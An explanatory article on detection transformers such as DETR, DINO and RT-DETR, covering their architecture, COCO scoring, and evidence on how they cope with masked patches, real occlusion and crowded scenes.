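# How detection transformers perform on difficult images: occlusion, clutter, corruption and adversarial perturbation

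## How a detection transformer works and how its robustness is measured

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it. Each entry has a rectangle around the object (the box), a class such as "dog" or "bicycle", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A detection transformer is a detector that uses attention, the central operation in modern language models, to predict every object in one pass. Researchers at Facebook AI published the first one, DETR, in 2020, and later detection transformers keep its basic design.

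Robustness is how well a detector maintains its accuracy on difficult images, which may show partly hidden objects, crowds, fog or blur, or contain pixels that an attacker has altered. Researchers usually measure accuracy on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes. Its 2017 edition has 118,000 images for training and 5,000 for validation, with an average of seven labelled objects per image.

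### From pixels to boxes

DETR, the detection transformer introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020), first passes an image through a backbone, a network that turns the image into features. The backbone is ResNet-50, a convolutional network (one that slides small learned filters across the image) already trained to classify photographs. It shrinks the image by a factor of 32 in each direction, so a photograph 800 pixels high and 1,056 wide, showing a cat and a dog, becomes a grid of 25 by 33 positions. Each of these 825 positions has 2,048 numbers that describe what lies in and around that patch of the photograph. A further layer reduces the 2,048 numbers to 256, producing one feature token per position. Because a transformer has no built-in way to represent order, DETR also gives each token a code for its place in the grid, made from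 sine and cosine waves.

The tokens then go through the encoder, six layers in which image regions exchange information. DETR uses global attention here, so every position reads every other. For position i the computation is

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d′) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d′)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here i is the position whose output is being computed, j is a position it takes information from, and m runs over all the positions. The vectors q, k and v (query, key and value) come from multiplying tokens by three learned matrices, and the place code goes into q and k but not into v. The dot product qᵢ·kⱼ is large when the two vectors point the same way. Each vector has d′ entries, 32 in DETR, and dividing by the square root of d′ keeps the scores from growing with d′. The exponential makes every score positive, and the denominator makes the weights αᵢⱼ for each i add up to 1. With only three positions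 and scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0, the weights would be about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the output would consist mostly of the first position's value. Each layer of DETR runs eight of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

When Carion and colleagues removed the encoder, accuracy fell by 3.9 points overall and by 6.0 points on large objects. Their maps of the attention weights suggest that the encoder already separates neighbouring objects.

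The decoder starts from 100 object queries, which are learned vectors that are the same for every photograph. (The q in the formula can stand for any vector, not only an object query.) Each of the decoder's six layers updates the object queries with information from one another and then from the encoder's output. Small networks then convert each query into a class, which can be "no object", and a box, given as centre, height and width relative to the image. For the cat and the dog, two queries should produce detections and the other 98 should produce "no object". The model can't produce more than 100 detections for any photograph.

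Carion and colleagues noticed that decoder attention falls mostly on the extremities of objects, such as heads and legs. They suggest that the encoder has already separated the objects, so the decoder needs only these extremities to determine the class and the box. This hypothesis is based on pictures of where the attention weights are large, which are weaker evidence than a test of which parts the detector needs.

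### One-to-one matching

During training the detector produces 100 outputs for a photograph with two labelled objects, and the training procedure has to decide which output answers for which object. DETR's rule is one-to-one matching: each real object goes to exactly one query, and every other query goes to "no object". Suppose that there are only three queries, with these costs:

| | Cat | Dog |
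|---|---|---|
| Query A | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Query B | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Query C | 0.8 | 0.7 |

A low cost means that the query's predicted class and box are close to the real ones. There are six ways to assign the cat and the dog to different queries. Assigning A to the cat and B to the dog gives the lowest total cost, 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The next-lowest total is 0.9, with A assigned to the cat and C to the dog, and the highest is 1.7. So A is trained to predict the cat, B the dog, and C "no object". B fits the cat slightly better than the dog (0.3 against 0.4), but it is assigned the dog because the rule minimises the total cost.

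In DETR the cost of pairing a query with an object is

cost = −p + 5 × (L1 distance between the boxes) + 2 × (generalised IoU loss)

where p is the probability that the query gives to the object's true class. The L1 distance adds up the differences in centre, height and width. The last term measures how badly the boxes overlap, and it still gives a useful signal when they do not overlap at all. With 100 queries and seven objects there are about 80 trillion possible assignments, so DETR uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method that finds the cheapest one without listing them. Training then raises the matched query's probability for the right class and pulls its box towards the real one. "No object" examples are so common that Carion and colleagues cut their weight in the class loss by a factor of ten.

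If the dog is removed from the photograph, A is still matched to the cat, and B, whose box fits the cat almost as well, is now trained to predict "no object". This is how DETR learns to detect the cat only once. Many older detectors predict several boxes for the same object and then remove duplicates with non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the highest-scoring box left. Carion and colleagues tried adding NMS after each decoder layer. It helped after the first layer, where the queries have not yet exchanged information and duplicates are common, but slightly hurt performance after the last layers because it deleted correct detections.

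Researchers most often compare DETR with Faster R-CNN and YOLO. Faster R-CNN uses one network to propose regions that may contain an object, then a second stage to classify them and adjust their boxes. The YOLO family skips the proposals and predicts boxes directly across the image, in its early versions as offsets from preset anchor boxes. Both traditionally rely on NMS. DETR and a Faster R-CNN that Carion and colleagues had strengthened with longer training both scored 42.0 on COCO, but DETR did better on large objects (61.1 against 53.4) and worse on small ones (20.5 against 26.6). The distinction between the families has since become less clear. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) presents the newest YOLO as "end-to-end", the term DETR's designers used for doing without hand-made steps. A modern transformer and a YOLO therefore differ in several ways at once, and a difference in robustness between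 them need not come from attention.

### Deformable attention and DINO

Global attention requires a lot of computation. The 825 positions in the example make 680,625 pairs in every head of every encoder layer, and doubling the resolution of the grid multiplies that number by 16. Small objects need a fine grid, which helps to explain why DETR is weak on them. Global attention is also slow to train. At the start, each weight is close to 1/825, so attention averages almost evenly over the whole picture. DETR needed 500 epochs (passes through the training set) to learn to concentrate the weights on particular positions.

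Zhu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Deformable DETR*, replaced it with deformable attention, in which each position or query reads only a few learned locations. Leaving out the learned matrices, one head computes

output = Σₖ Aₖ x(p + Δpₖ)

The reference point p is the reading position itself in the encoder, while in the decoder the network predicts it from the object query. Each Δpₖ is a learned offset from p, x(·) is the feature at the resulting location (interpolated if the location falls between grid positions), and the weights Aₖ sum to 1. By default, each head samples four points on each of four feature grids of different fineness, so eight heads take 128 samples regardless of image size. Global attention still connects the object queries to one another.

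In global attention, given by the first formula, the weight on a location depends on a comparison between the reading vector and the content there. Deformable attention computes both the offsets and the weights from the reading vector alone, before sampling anything. If something disturbs that vector, the layer may sample the wrong locations as well as weight them wrongly.

On clean COCO images, Deformable DETR reached an average precision of 43.8 after 50 epochs. A higher-resolution DETR reached 35.3 after 50 epochs and needed 500 to reach 43.3. Compared with that 500-epoch model, Deformable DETR scored higher on small objects (26.4 against 22.5) but lower on large ones (58.0 against 61.1). Zhu and colleagues made up the difference on large objects by letting each decoder layer correct the boxes from the layer before it.

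DINO builds on Deformable DETR and two later variants, DAB-DETR and DN-DETR. (DINOv2 and DINOv3, pre-trained backbones that some newer detectors use, are different systems.) *DINO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses 900 object queries and treats part of each one as an explicit box that the decoder refines layer by layer. Its main addition is contrastive denoising, in which the decoder also receives copies of the true boxes with random errors during training. It is trained to recover the real box from copies with small errors and to predict "no object" for copies with larger errors. These negative examples are close to real objects, so using them trains the detector to reject the near misses that cause duplicate detections.

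DINO also takes its starting boxes from the most promising encoder features, but it keeps the rest of each query, the content part, as a learned vector. Zhang and colleagues explain that a single encoder feature may cover several objects, or only part of one, and could mislead the decoder, a concern that matters for crowded images. A third change uses the error in one layer's boxes to correct the previous layer as well as that layer.

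With a ResNet-50 backbone and 12 epochs of training, DN-DETR scored 43.4 and the full DINO scored 47.9. Better tuning and an older method of query selection account for 3.1 of the 4.5-point difference, and DINO's three new ideas account for the other 1.4. A much larger DINO, with extra training on the Objects365 detection dataset, reached 63.3 on COCO's test set. Its designers report that it was the first end-to-end transformer to lead the COCO leaderboard.

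### The family in 2026

The largest DINO was far too slow for live video, and much of the work since has focused on speed. *DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection* (2023) introduced RT-DETR, which scored 53.1 at 108 frames per second. *Probing the 3D Object-Level Understanding of Pre-Trained Detection Transformers* (2026) attributes the gain mainly to the insight that ordinary detection does not need attention within and across feature grids at the same time. RT-DETR handles the two separately, whereas Deformable DETR combines them. RT-DETR's successors mostly changed the training or the box prediction. D-FINE, for instance, refines a probability distribution for the box coordinates instead of predicting fixed numbers. Other variants, such as H-DETR, match several queries to the same object during part of the training to give the network more positive examples, but still use one-to-one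 predictions at inference.

*RT-DETRv4* (2025) reports 57.0 for its largest model. In *RF-DETR*, Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) put a DINOv2 backbone under a lightweight detector and train thousands of configurations together, so that users can choose a balance of speed and accuracy afterwards. They claim the first real-time detector above 60. *Revisiting Real-Time Detection Transformer with Efficient Encoder Design* (Huang, Kane and colleagues, 2026) introduces Le-DETR, which is designed to reduce the resources needed for training and uses about 80% fewer images to pretrain its backbone. The newest detector, *GTR* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), replaces attention in the backbone with a recurrent scan over the image but keeps a DETR-style decoder. The paper compares it with RF-DETR, YOLO26 and ECDet, a 2026 detector whose backbone uses ordinary attention.

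| Detector (version) | COCO mAP | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR (ResNet-101) | 54.3 | *DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection* |
| Le-DETR (X) | 55.1 | Huang and colleagues |
| YOLO26 (X) | 56.9 | Feng and colleagues |
| RT-DETRv4 (X) | 57.0 | *RT-DETRv4* |
| ECDet (X) | 57.9 | Feng and colleagues |
| RF-DETR (X) | 58.6 | Feng and colleagues |
| GTR (X) | 59.4 | Feng and colleagues |
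| RF-DETR (2x-large) | above 60 | Robinson and colleagues |

The ranking in this table is somewhat unreliable, because extra training data changes the scores by more than most of the gaps between models. GTR's L version scores 58.9 with Objects365 training but 55.5 without it, which is below the 57.0 that ECDet's L version scores without it. Huang and colleagues found that RT-DETRv2, an earlier successor of RT-DETR, drops from 53.4 to 51.6 when its backbone doesn't get its usual pretraining. Their paper also reports Le-DETR-X's score inconsistently, as 55.1 in the results table and 54.7 in the discussion. Converting a finished model can affect its score more than its design does. When Robinson and colleagues converted D-FINE to lower-precision arithmetic, its score fell from 55.1 to 0.5, and a change to the export code brought it back to 55.0.

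Published comparisons are more informative about which models score well than about which ones people use. Papers in this literature commonly use RT-DETR and its numbered successors as reference points. Detection transformers have also been used in assistive devices. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of navigation aids for blind and low-vision people, describes a DETR-based obstacle detector that works with a miniature camera and a phone app.

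Robinson and colleagues also argue that recent specialist detectors have in effect overfitted to COCO and do worse on real-world data that looks different. This claim favours their own detector, RF-DETR, which they built to transfer to other datasets. But if they are even partly right, a detector's place in the table is a poor guide to how well it will perform on difficult images.

### What the scores count

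Detection scores are based on intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the real box is 10 by 10 and the predicted box is the same size but sits 2 units too far to the right. They share 8 × 10 = 80 units of area and together cover 120, so the IoU is 0.67. This detection counts as correct at an IoU threshold of 0.50 but not at 0.75.

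Average precision combines this test with the confidence scores. Imagine one class, "cat", and a photograph with two cats. The detector returns three boxes:

- confidence 0.9, an almost perfect box on the first cat;
- confidence 0.8, a second box on the same cat, which counts as an error because each real object can be found only once;
- confidence 0.7, the shifted box from the last paragraph, on the second cat.

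Going down the list, we calculate precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real cats found so far) after each box. At a threshold of 0.50, precision is 1 and recall is one half after the first box. After the third, precision is two thirds and recall is 1. Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall, here about (1 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.83. At a threshold of 0.70 or above, the shifted box no longer counts as correct, so recall never exceeds one half and average precision is 0.50.

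COCO repeats the calculation at ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The shifted box passes four of them, so the average is (4 × 0.83 + 6 × 0.50) / 10, or about 63 on a scale of 0 to 100. Averaging this score over all classes gives the mean average precision (mAP). Every COCO figure above is an mAP score, though many papers call it AP.

On difficult images, a drop in mAP can mean that the detector missed objects or that it found them but drew the boxes loosely, and mAP alone does not distinguish the two. mAP also rewards extra low-confidence detections. Carion and colleagues gained about 2 points by replacing each "no object" prediction with the query's second-highest-scoring class, at that class's own low confidence. A working system would normally discard such guesses, so its performance at a fixed confidence cut-off can differ from what mAP suggests.

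Robustness studies often divide one mAP by another. Retained accuracy is the score on difficult images divided by the same model's score on clean ones. Take two invented detectors:

| | Clean mAP | Difficult mAP | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector P | 60 | 42 | 0.70 |
| Detector Q | 45 | 36 | 0.80 |

P scores six points higher than Q on the difficult images but retains a smaller share of its clean score. The stronger model has the lower ratio whenever its percentage lead shrinks, and P's lead over Q falls from 33% on clean images to 17% on difficult ones. P is still the better choice for foggy roads. The ratio helps show whether a design choice protects against fog, but it needs to be read alongside both raw scores. A detector that scores 10 on clean images and 9 in fog retains 0.90 and is useless in both. A ratio can also fall for reasons unrelated to fog, such as extra training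 data that helped only on clean photographs.

### Average, natural and worst-case difficulty

"Is this detector robust?" can mean at least three different things, and a good answer to one does not carry over to the others.

Robustness can mean a detector's average performance on degraded images. To measure it, researchers add noise, blur, fog or compression to clean photographs at several strengths and average the detector's scores. Each degraded image contains the same objects as its clean original, so retained accuracy is easy to interpret. However, the average depends on which types of degradation the benchmark includes. A detector that scores 50 under blur, 40 under fog and 10 under noise averages 33, but it would average 45 on a benchmark without noise.

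Robustness can also mean how well the detector performs on photographs that are naturally hard, such as those of pedestrians behind parked cars or shoppers in a crowd. These images are closer to what a deployed detector encounters, but they have no matching clean version, such as the same street scene with the pedestrian in full view. Researchers must compare hard photographs with easier ones, which may also differ in distance, lighting and object size, so the cause of a drop in performance is harder to identify.

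Or it can mean: how badly can someone who wants the detector to fail make it do? Here the relevant quantity is a minimum,

worst-case score = min over all δ with |δ| ≤ ε of score(x + δ)

where x is the image, δ is the change to its pixels, and ε is the perturbation budget, the most that any pixel value may move. A budget of 8/255 means at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Suppose a detector finds the dog under 99 of 100 permitted changes. Its average is 99%. Its worst case is 0, because an attacker needs only the hundredth.

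Nobody can try every permitted change to an image, so an attack searches for a damaging one. The detector's score under attack is therefore an upper limit on its worst-case score. If a detector still scores well, it may be robust, or the search may have been too weak to find a change that would lower the score.

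## Hidden objects: masking experiments and real occlusion

Occlusion occurs when something in front of an object hides part of it. Researchers test how well detectors handle it either by blacking out parts of ordinary photographs or by collecting photographs in which one object stands in front of another. The claim that DETR detects occluded objects unusually well comes from a test of the first kind.

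### Blacking out patches

Zou, Zhang and Wijaya (2023), in *Investigating the Robustness and Properties of Detection Transformers (DETR) Toward Difficult Images*, compared DETR with YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN on occlusion and adversarial stickers, and with YOLOv5 alone on corruptions such as noise. For the occlusion test they used COCO128, a set of 128 COCO photographs. They divided each photograph into a grid of 10 by 10 patches, chose some of the patches at random and set every pixel in them to zero, which makes them black. The masking ratio is the share of patches blacked out, so a ratio of 0.2 means 20 black patches out of 100. They ran four separate trials to reduce the influence of any one random choice of patches. These are the mAP scores:

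| Masking ratio | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 34.2 | 16.1 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| YOLOv5 | 30.4 | 13.7 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 29.9 | 13.2 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

They also masked salient regions, the parts of a picture that carry the most information about its objects. They counted the area with the top 20% of this information as salient, without explaining how they measured it, and blacked out 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of that area. They give no scores for this test and only describe example pictures. With 20% of the salient area blacked out, DETR did best, followed by YOLOv5 and then Faster R-CNN. In one picture, DETR detected both a potted plant and a vase at over 90%, while the other two each found only one class, at below 80%. With 40% or more blacked out, all three missed objects and made false detections.

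Zou and colleagues conclude that DETR handles slight occlusion better than the other two detectors, but that its attention helps little once too much of the image is missing. In their abstract, they claim more broadly that DETR resists information loss well.

### How much the masking scores show

DETR has the highest score at ratios of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. But a higher score need not mean a slower decline. Zou and colleagues give no scores for the unmasked photographs, so it is impossible to calculate retained accuracy in the usual sense. The nearest substitute is the share of its score at 0.2 that each detector keeps as the masking increases:

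| | Kept at 0.4 | Kept at 0.6 | Kept at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 47.1% | 12.3% | 3.8% |
| YOLOv5 | 45.1% | 13.0% | 4.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 44.1% | 9.0% | 4.0% |

DETR keeps the most at 0.4, YOLOv5 keeps the most at 0.6, and DETR keeps the least at 0.8. The last column deserves little weight because all three detectors are useless by then, and rounding alone could reverse the order of DETR and Faster R-CNN. Still, the table provides no evidence that DETR generally declines more slowly. Zou and colleagues cite the loss at each step as evidence of DETR's resistance, but from 0.6 to 0.8 DETR loses 69% of its remaining score, more than YOLOv5 (65%) or Faster R-CNN (56%).

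DETR's lead at a masking ratio of 0.2 may only reflect its lead on clean photographs. *Hands-on Evaluation of Visual Transformers for Object Recognition and Detection* (2025) reports 42.0 for DETR and 36.9 for Faster R-CNN on unmasked COCO images, so DETR's score is 1.14 times as high. At that masking ratio, DETR's 34.2 is also 1.14 times Faster R-CNN's 29.9. The comparison is rough because the photographs differ and Zou and colleagues do not name the backbones they used in the masking test. But if DETR had a similar lead on clean images in their experiment, masking at 0.2 lowered both detectors' scores by about the same proportion.

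The photographs are also a problem, because detectors trained on COCO have already been trained on them, unmasked and labeled. According to Ultralytics' *COCO128 Dataset*, the set consists of the first 128 images of COCO's 2017 training set and is meant for debugging and sanity checks. DETR's designers trained it for 500 epochs, so it may have processed each photograph 500 times, and some of its success on the masked versions could come from memorization.

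The set is also very small. Only 71 of COCO's 80 classes appear in it, and mAP gives each class equal weight, so a class can contribute up to 1.4 points even if it has only one object. Three classes could therefore account for DETR's 3.8-point lead over YOLOv5 at 0.2, and a single class could account for DETR's entire score at 0.8.

Zou and colleagues also ignored predicted boxes that overlapped the target box by less than 50%. Such boxes normally count as false alarms and lower the score. If a detector mistook a cluster of black squares for a television, the score would not reflect the error.

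Object size may also help to explain DETR's lead. In a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels, each patch is 64 by 48 pixels. An object that fits inside one patch has a 20% chance of being completely hidden at a masking ratio of 0.2 and an 80% chance at 0.8. For an object that covers exactly four patches, the chances are about 0.1% and 40%. Random masking is therefore more likely to remove small objects, which DETR is worst at finding even in clean photographs. A detector that gets more of its score from large objects should lose less of that score under masking, whether or not it can fill in missing parts.

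### Patch removal in image classifiers

Zou and colleagues attribute DETR's performance to its global attention, which they argue lets the model make up for a missing part with information from elsewhere in the picture. They support this with maps of DETR's attention. Both the argument and the test appeared earlier in research on image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture.

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, tested classifiers that cut the picture into patches and use attention from the first layer, with no convolutional backbone. They divided each of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a large classification dataset, into 14 by 14 patches and masked randomly chosen patches by setting them to zero. With half of the patches masked, a vision transformer called DeiT-S still labelled 70% of the images correctly, compared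 with 0.1% for ResNet50, a convolutional network of about the same size. A larger transformer, DeiT-B, labelled 37% correctly with 90% of the patches masked. The transformers also did better than ResNet50 when only the salient patches or only the background was masked. The researchers identified the salient patches using the attention of DINO, a vision transformer that shares its name with a detector but is a different model.

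In masking experiments, the deeper layers of a vision transformer attended to the patches that were still visible. The correlation between the features computed from an original image and those from a version with half the image blacked out was 0.77 for DeiT-B and only 0.13 for ResNet50. This fits the idea that attention can use the visible patches to compensate for the missing ones.

However, ResNet50's collapse is partly a reaction to the black pixels themselves. In another experiment Naseer and colleagues shrank each picture to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in the corner of a black square of 224 by 224. Nothing was missing except some resolution. DeiT-S scored 62.9% and ResNet50 5.4%. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) calls this kind of error missingness bias: a convolutional network slides its filters over a blacked-out region as it does over any other, so the blackness affects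 its answer. A vision transformer can leave out the tokens for that region altogether. With the tokens left out, a vision transformer correctly classifies masked images that ResNet-50 assigns to plausible but wrong categories, as examples in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) show. (Naseer and colleagues did not take this route; their transformers also had to process the black pixels.)

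Newer convolutional networks tolerate missing patches much better than ResNet-50 does. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) repeats the patch test with ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small windows. Swin was only slightly more robust, both to missing patches and to simulated objects placed in front of the target. The gap is wider in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024), where the smallest Swin fell from 97.2% to 88.0% between the lightest and heaviest masking, and the smallest ConvNeXt from 97.2% to 57.6%. But ResNet-50 fell from 96.7% to 1.1%, so comparing DeiT with ResNet-50 greatly exaggerates the difference between attention and convolution.

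Training also affects robustness to occlusion. *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (2017) found that convolutional networks lose accuracy more slowly under occlusion if their training images have random areas erased. *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* (2022) found that pre-training on masked images made both a vision transformer and a ResNet-50 considerably more robust, as did removing patches during training. Naseer and colleagues note that the DeiT models were trained with extensive data augmentation, so part of DeiT's advantage over ResNet50 may come from its training.

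### Why the result may not carry over to detectors

DETR applies attention only after a ResNet has processed the image, and ResNet50 is the network that failed in the patch tests. Each feature token depends on a wide area of the image, so a black square can also distort the tokens for visible regions around it, and the encoder can only combine the tokens it receives. Faster R-CNN often uses the same kind of backbone, which may be one reason its score falls about as much as DETR's. ResNet50's 0.1% in the patch tests does not carry over directly to detectors, because COCO training changes the backbone and detectors process images at a higher resolution.

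The size of the black patches relative to the object also differs. When Naseer and colleagues used much larger patches, on a 4 by 4 grid, the gap between transformers and convolutional networks shrank considerably. They suggest that large patches remove every cue to the object, leaving no information about it for attention to use. ImageNet pictures usually show one prominent object. In COCO, an object that spans a quarter of the image's width and height covers only 2.5 by 2.5 patches in the grid that Zou and colleagues used, so the patches are very large relative to the object.

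A classifier can correctly label a dog from its head alone, but a detector also has to work out where the dog ends so that it can draw a box around it. In a masking test, the true box still includes the blacked-out part of the dog. If the black patches cover the right-hand third of the dog and the detector draws its box around the rest, the IoU is 0.67, which is too low for most of COCO's thresholds. The surroundings, such as a lead or a person holding it, may well help to identify the dog without showing where its tail is.

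A more direct test of whether a detector fills in missing parts from context would hide an object and its surroundings separately. *Robust Object Detection under Occlusion with Context-Aware CompositionalNets* (2020) introduces a benchmark of this kind for vehicles, which covers 20 to 80% of the object and up to 60% of the area around it. If DETR relied on context more than Faster R-CNN does, covering the surroundings should reduce its accuracy more. Zou and colleagues masked objects and surroundings together, so their scores cannot show whether this happens.

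### How a black square differs from a real obstacle

When a parked car hides part of a pedestrian, the car has edges and textures of its own, and the detector has to find it too. The detector must therefore assign each visible piece to the car or the pedestrian. This is harder when both objects belong to the same class, as when people in a crowd hide one another. A black square also hides part of the pedestrian, but it doesn't add a second object that the detector could confuse with the first.

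In another respect, black squares are harder than real occlusion, because training images rarely contain them but often contain partly hidden objects. Wei, Wang and Bhalerao (2024), in *COCO-OLAC*, labelled 30,000 COCO training images by hand for occlusion. By their counts, 78% of the images contain at least one partly hidden object, and 40% contain one that is more than half hidden. A masking test may therefore underestimate how well a detector handles real occlusion.

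The correct box also differs between real occlusion and masking. COCO's outlines cover only the visible part of an object, so a tight box around the head and shoulders is correct for the pedestrian behind the car. The same box is too short for a pedestrian whose legs are hidden by black squares added after annotation.

Finally, randomly scattered squares usually leave some of every region visible, whereas a real obstacle tends to hide one connected part. This matters when comparing architectures because transformers seem to have the greatest advantage when the occlusion is scattered. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) reports that transformers perform substantially better under scattered occlusion than convolutional networks of similar clean accuracy. It also concludes that generic augmentation is not enough when most of the vehicle is hidden.

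In an experiment in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), the type of obstacle added to training images affected how well Faster R-CNN detected occluded vehicles. The detector was first trained on images of unobstructed vehicles and tested on COCO photographs of vehicles with real obstacles in front of them. Its average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.50 was 77.2 with no occlusion and 24.6 at the heaviest level. Blanking out areas of the training images, known as cutout, raised the second figure to 33.3, while pasting other objects over the vehicles raised it to 45.6. The gain from cutout was less than half the gain from pasted objects.

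### Benchmarks of real occlusion

Zhan, Xie and Zisserman built two benchmarks from the COCO validation set in *A Tri-Layer Plugin to Improve Occluded Detection* (2022). Separated COCO contains 3,522 objects whose visible area is in several pieces, such as a car behind a row of horses. Occluded COCO contains 5,550 objects that are partly hidden but whose visible area is in one piece.

They selected the objects automatically. First, a model predicts each object's full shape, including the hidden part. For example, an umbrella is probably behind a person if the umbrella's full shape overlaps the visible part of the person more than the person's full shape overlaps the visible part of the umbrella. A second model then estimates how far each is from the camera, and the pair counts only if the umbrella is further away.

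The score is recall, so false alarms do not affect it. An object counts as found if the detector reports it with a confidence above 0.3 and an outline whose IoU with the true visible outline is above 0.75. MMDetection, an open-source detection toolbox, also uses outlines in its code for the two benchmarks. A standard DETR produces only boxes, so it cannot be scored without an extra component.

Zhan and colleagues tested versions of Mask R-CNN, which extends Faster R-CNN to predict object outlines, with Swin backbones. Under this strict rule, the smallest found 58.8% of the partly occluded objects and 31.9% of the separated ones. The largest had a box mAP almost six points higher on ordinary COCO (51.9 against 46.0), but still found only 62.9% and 36.3%. The tests show how attention in the backbone performs, but they included no detection transformer.

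Simpler benchmarks select whole images. COCO-OCC, from *Occlusion-Aware Instance Segmentation via BiLayer Network Architectures* (2022), consists of 1,005 validation images in which objects' bounding boxes overlap by at least 0.2. Wei and colleagues object to using box overlap because it does not measure how much of the object behind is hidden. Two boxes can overlap at the corners without either object covering the other. They instead estimated by eye how much of each object was hidden and classified each image by its most heavily hidden object. "Low" means that nothing is hidden, "mid" that at most half of that object is, and "high" that more than half is.

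Wei and colleagues then tested models for panoptic segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel to an object or to a background region such as sky. Three of the models, MaskFormer, Mask2Former and Mask DINO, are close relatives of detection transformers and use queries in the same way. The other three are convolutional designs. The scores below are panoptic quality for countable objects, which combines how many objects a model finds with how well its outlines fit:

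| Model | Low occlusion | High occlusion | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panoptic DeepLab | 47.8 | 31.0 | 0.65 |
| Panoptic FCN | 56.1 | 40.4 | 0.72 |
| Panoptic FPN | 53.2 | 39.0 | 0.73 |
| MaskFormer | 58.8 | 44.0 | 0.75 |
| Mask2Former | 64.4 | 51.3 | 0.80 |
| Mask DINO | 63.1 | 53.3 | 0.84 |

This is better evidence for transformers than the masking test, because the occlusion is real and there are 5,000 images. All three query-based models have higher ratios than all three convolutional ones. But Wei and colleagues do not state the backbones, and MaskFormer is barely ahead of Panoptic FPN. The ratio also depends on training. When they retrained Mask2Former with a ResNet-50 backbone on their 30,000 images, it scored 53.5 at low occlusion and 38.2 at high occlusion. Its ratio was 0.71, down from 0.80 and below Panoptic FPN's 0.73. The images with high occlusion may also contain more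 objects and smaller ones, so the drop may not be due to occlusion alone.

*Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (Yuanzhi He, 2026) examines what a detection transformer outputs when an object is almost completely hidden. It uses Grounding DINO, a version of DINO that searches for whatever a user names in words. The two models perform similarly on ordinary COCO. With the same ResNet-50 backbone and 12 epochs of training, *Grounding DINO* (2023) reports 48.1 for its model and 49.0 for DINO. The occlusion experiment placed a target, such as a soup can, behind a wall of 3 to 12 other food items in a robot simulator. The simulator records which pixels belong to which object, so the target's true visibility is known in every scene.

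With three items in the way, at least 40 pixels of the target were visible in every scene. With twelve, that much was visible in only 12% of scenes. Grounding DINO still reported the target in 95% of scenes with three items and 92% with twelve, and its average confidence was 0.40 in both cases. Under the heaviest occlusion, its confident boxes were all on similar objects nearby, not on the target. Even with the target in full view, only 29% of the confident boxes were on it. In a sense the detector was right, since the query named a category and another member of that category was in view. But a robot that moved its camera only when confidence was low would rarely move, even though another viewpoint would have revealed the target in every scene.

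The experiment also included OWLv2 and SAM 3, two other transformer-based models that find objects from a text description. OWLv2's confidence did fall, from 0.12 to 0.04, but both models also lost the target under heavy occlusion. The experiment included no convolutional detector, so the weakness may not be specific to transformers.

The finding extends beyond simulation. In 40 real video clips, He counted a frame as occluded if the main object's visible area fell below 30% of its median for the clip. An object moving away from the camera could also meet this criterion without being occluded. Of these frames, 99% still had a detection, but 94% of those detections missed the object.

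## Crowded and cluttered scenes

A busy photograph can be difficult in several ways. It may contain a very large number of objects, like an aerial view of a car park. Objects of one class may overlap, like people in a queue, so that the detector has to separate one person from the next. The background may also resemble the objects, as when mannequins stand in a shop window behind the shoppers. Not using NMS should help detection transformers with overlap, but their limited number of object queries could hurt them when there are many objects.

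Most of the evidence concerns how many objects a scene contains and how much they overlap. The main crowd benchmarks do not separately test backgrounds that resemble the target. The closest evidence on lookalikes comes from the occlusion experiment by He, in which Grounding DINO put its confident boxes on similar items near the hidden target.

### Why removing NMS should help

Suppose two people of the same height stand close together. Their boxes are each 100 pixels wide, and one is 25 pixels to the right of the other. The boxes share 75 pixels of width and together cover 125, so their IoU is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, NMS deletes the lower-scoring box, even if both are perfect. A threshold of 0.7 would keep both, but it would also keep any duplicate whose IoU with the best box is below 0.7. A detection transformer can output the two boxes from separate queries, and no later step deletes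 either.

Such pairs are common in crowds. *Progressive End-to-End Object Detection in Crowded Scenes* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for CrowdHuman, a dataset with 15,000 training photographs and 4,370 for validation. An average image has 22.6 people and 2.4 overlaps with an IoU above 0.5. If NMS at 0.5 removed one correct box for each of these overlaps, it would lose almost 11% of the people. In CityPersons, a dataset of street scenes with 6.5 people and 0.32 overlaps per image, the loss would be about 5%. COCO has only 0.015 overlaps per image by the paper's class-averaged count, so a good COCO score is weak evidence that a detector handles crowds well.

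Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Distinct Query for End-to-End Object Detection*, measured on COCO how much detectors depend on NMS. ATSS, a convolutional detector, scored 39.5 at its best NMS threshold and 19.6 without NMS. Their own detection transformer, DDQ DETR, contains a similar filtering step, but removing it at inference lowered the score from 51.3 to 50.7, because the model's queries already produced few duplicates.

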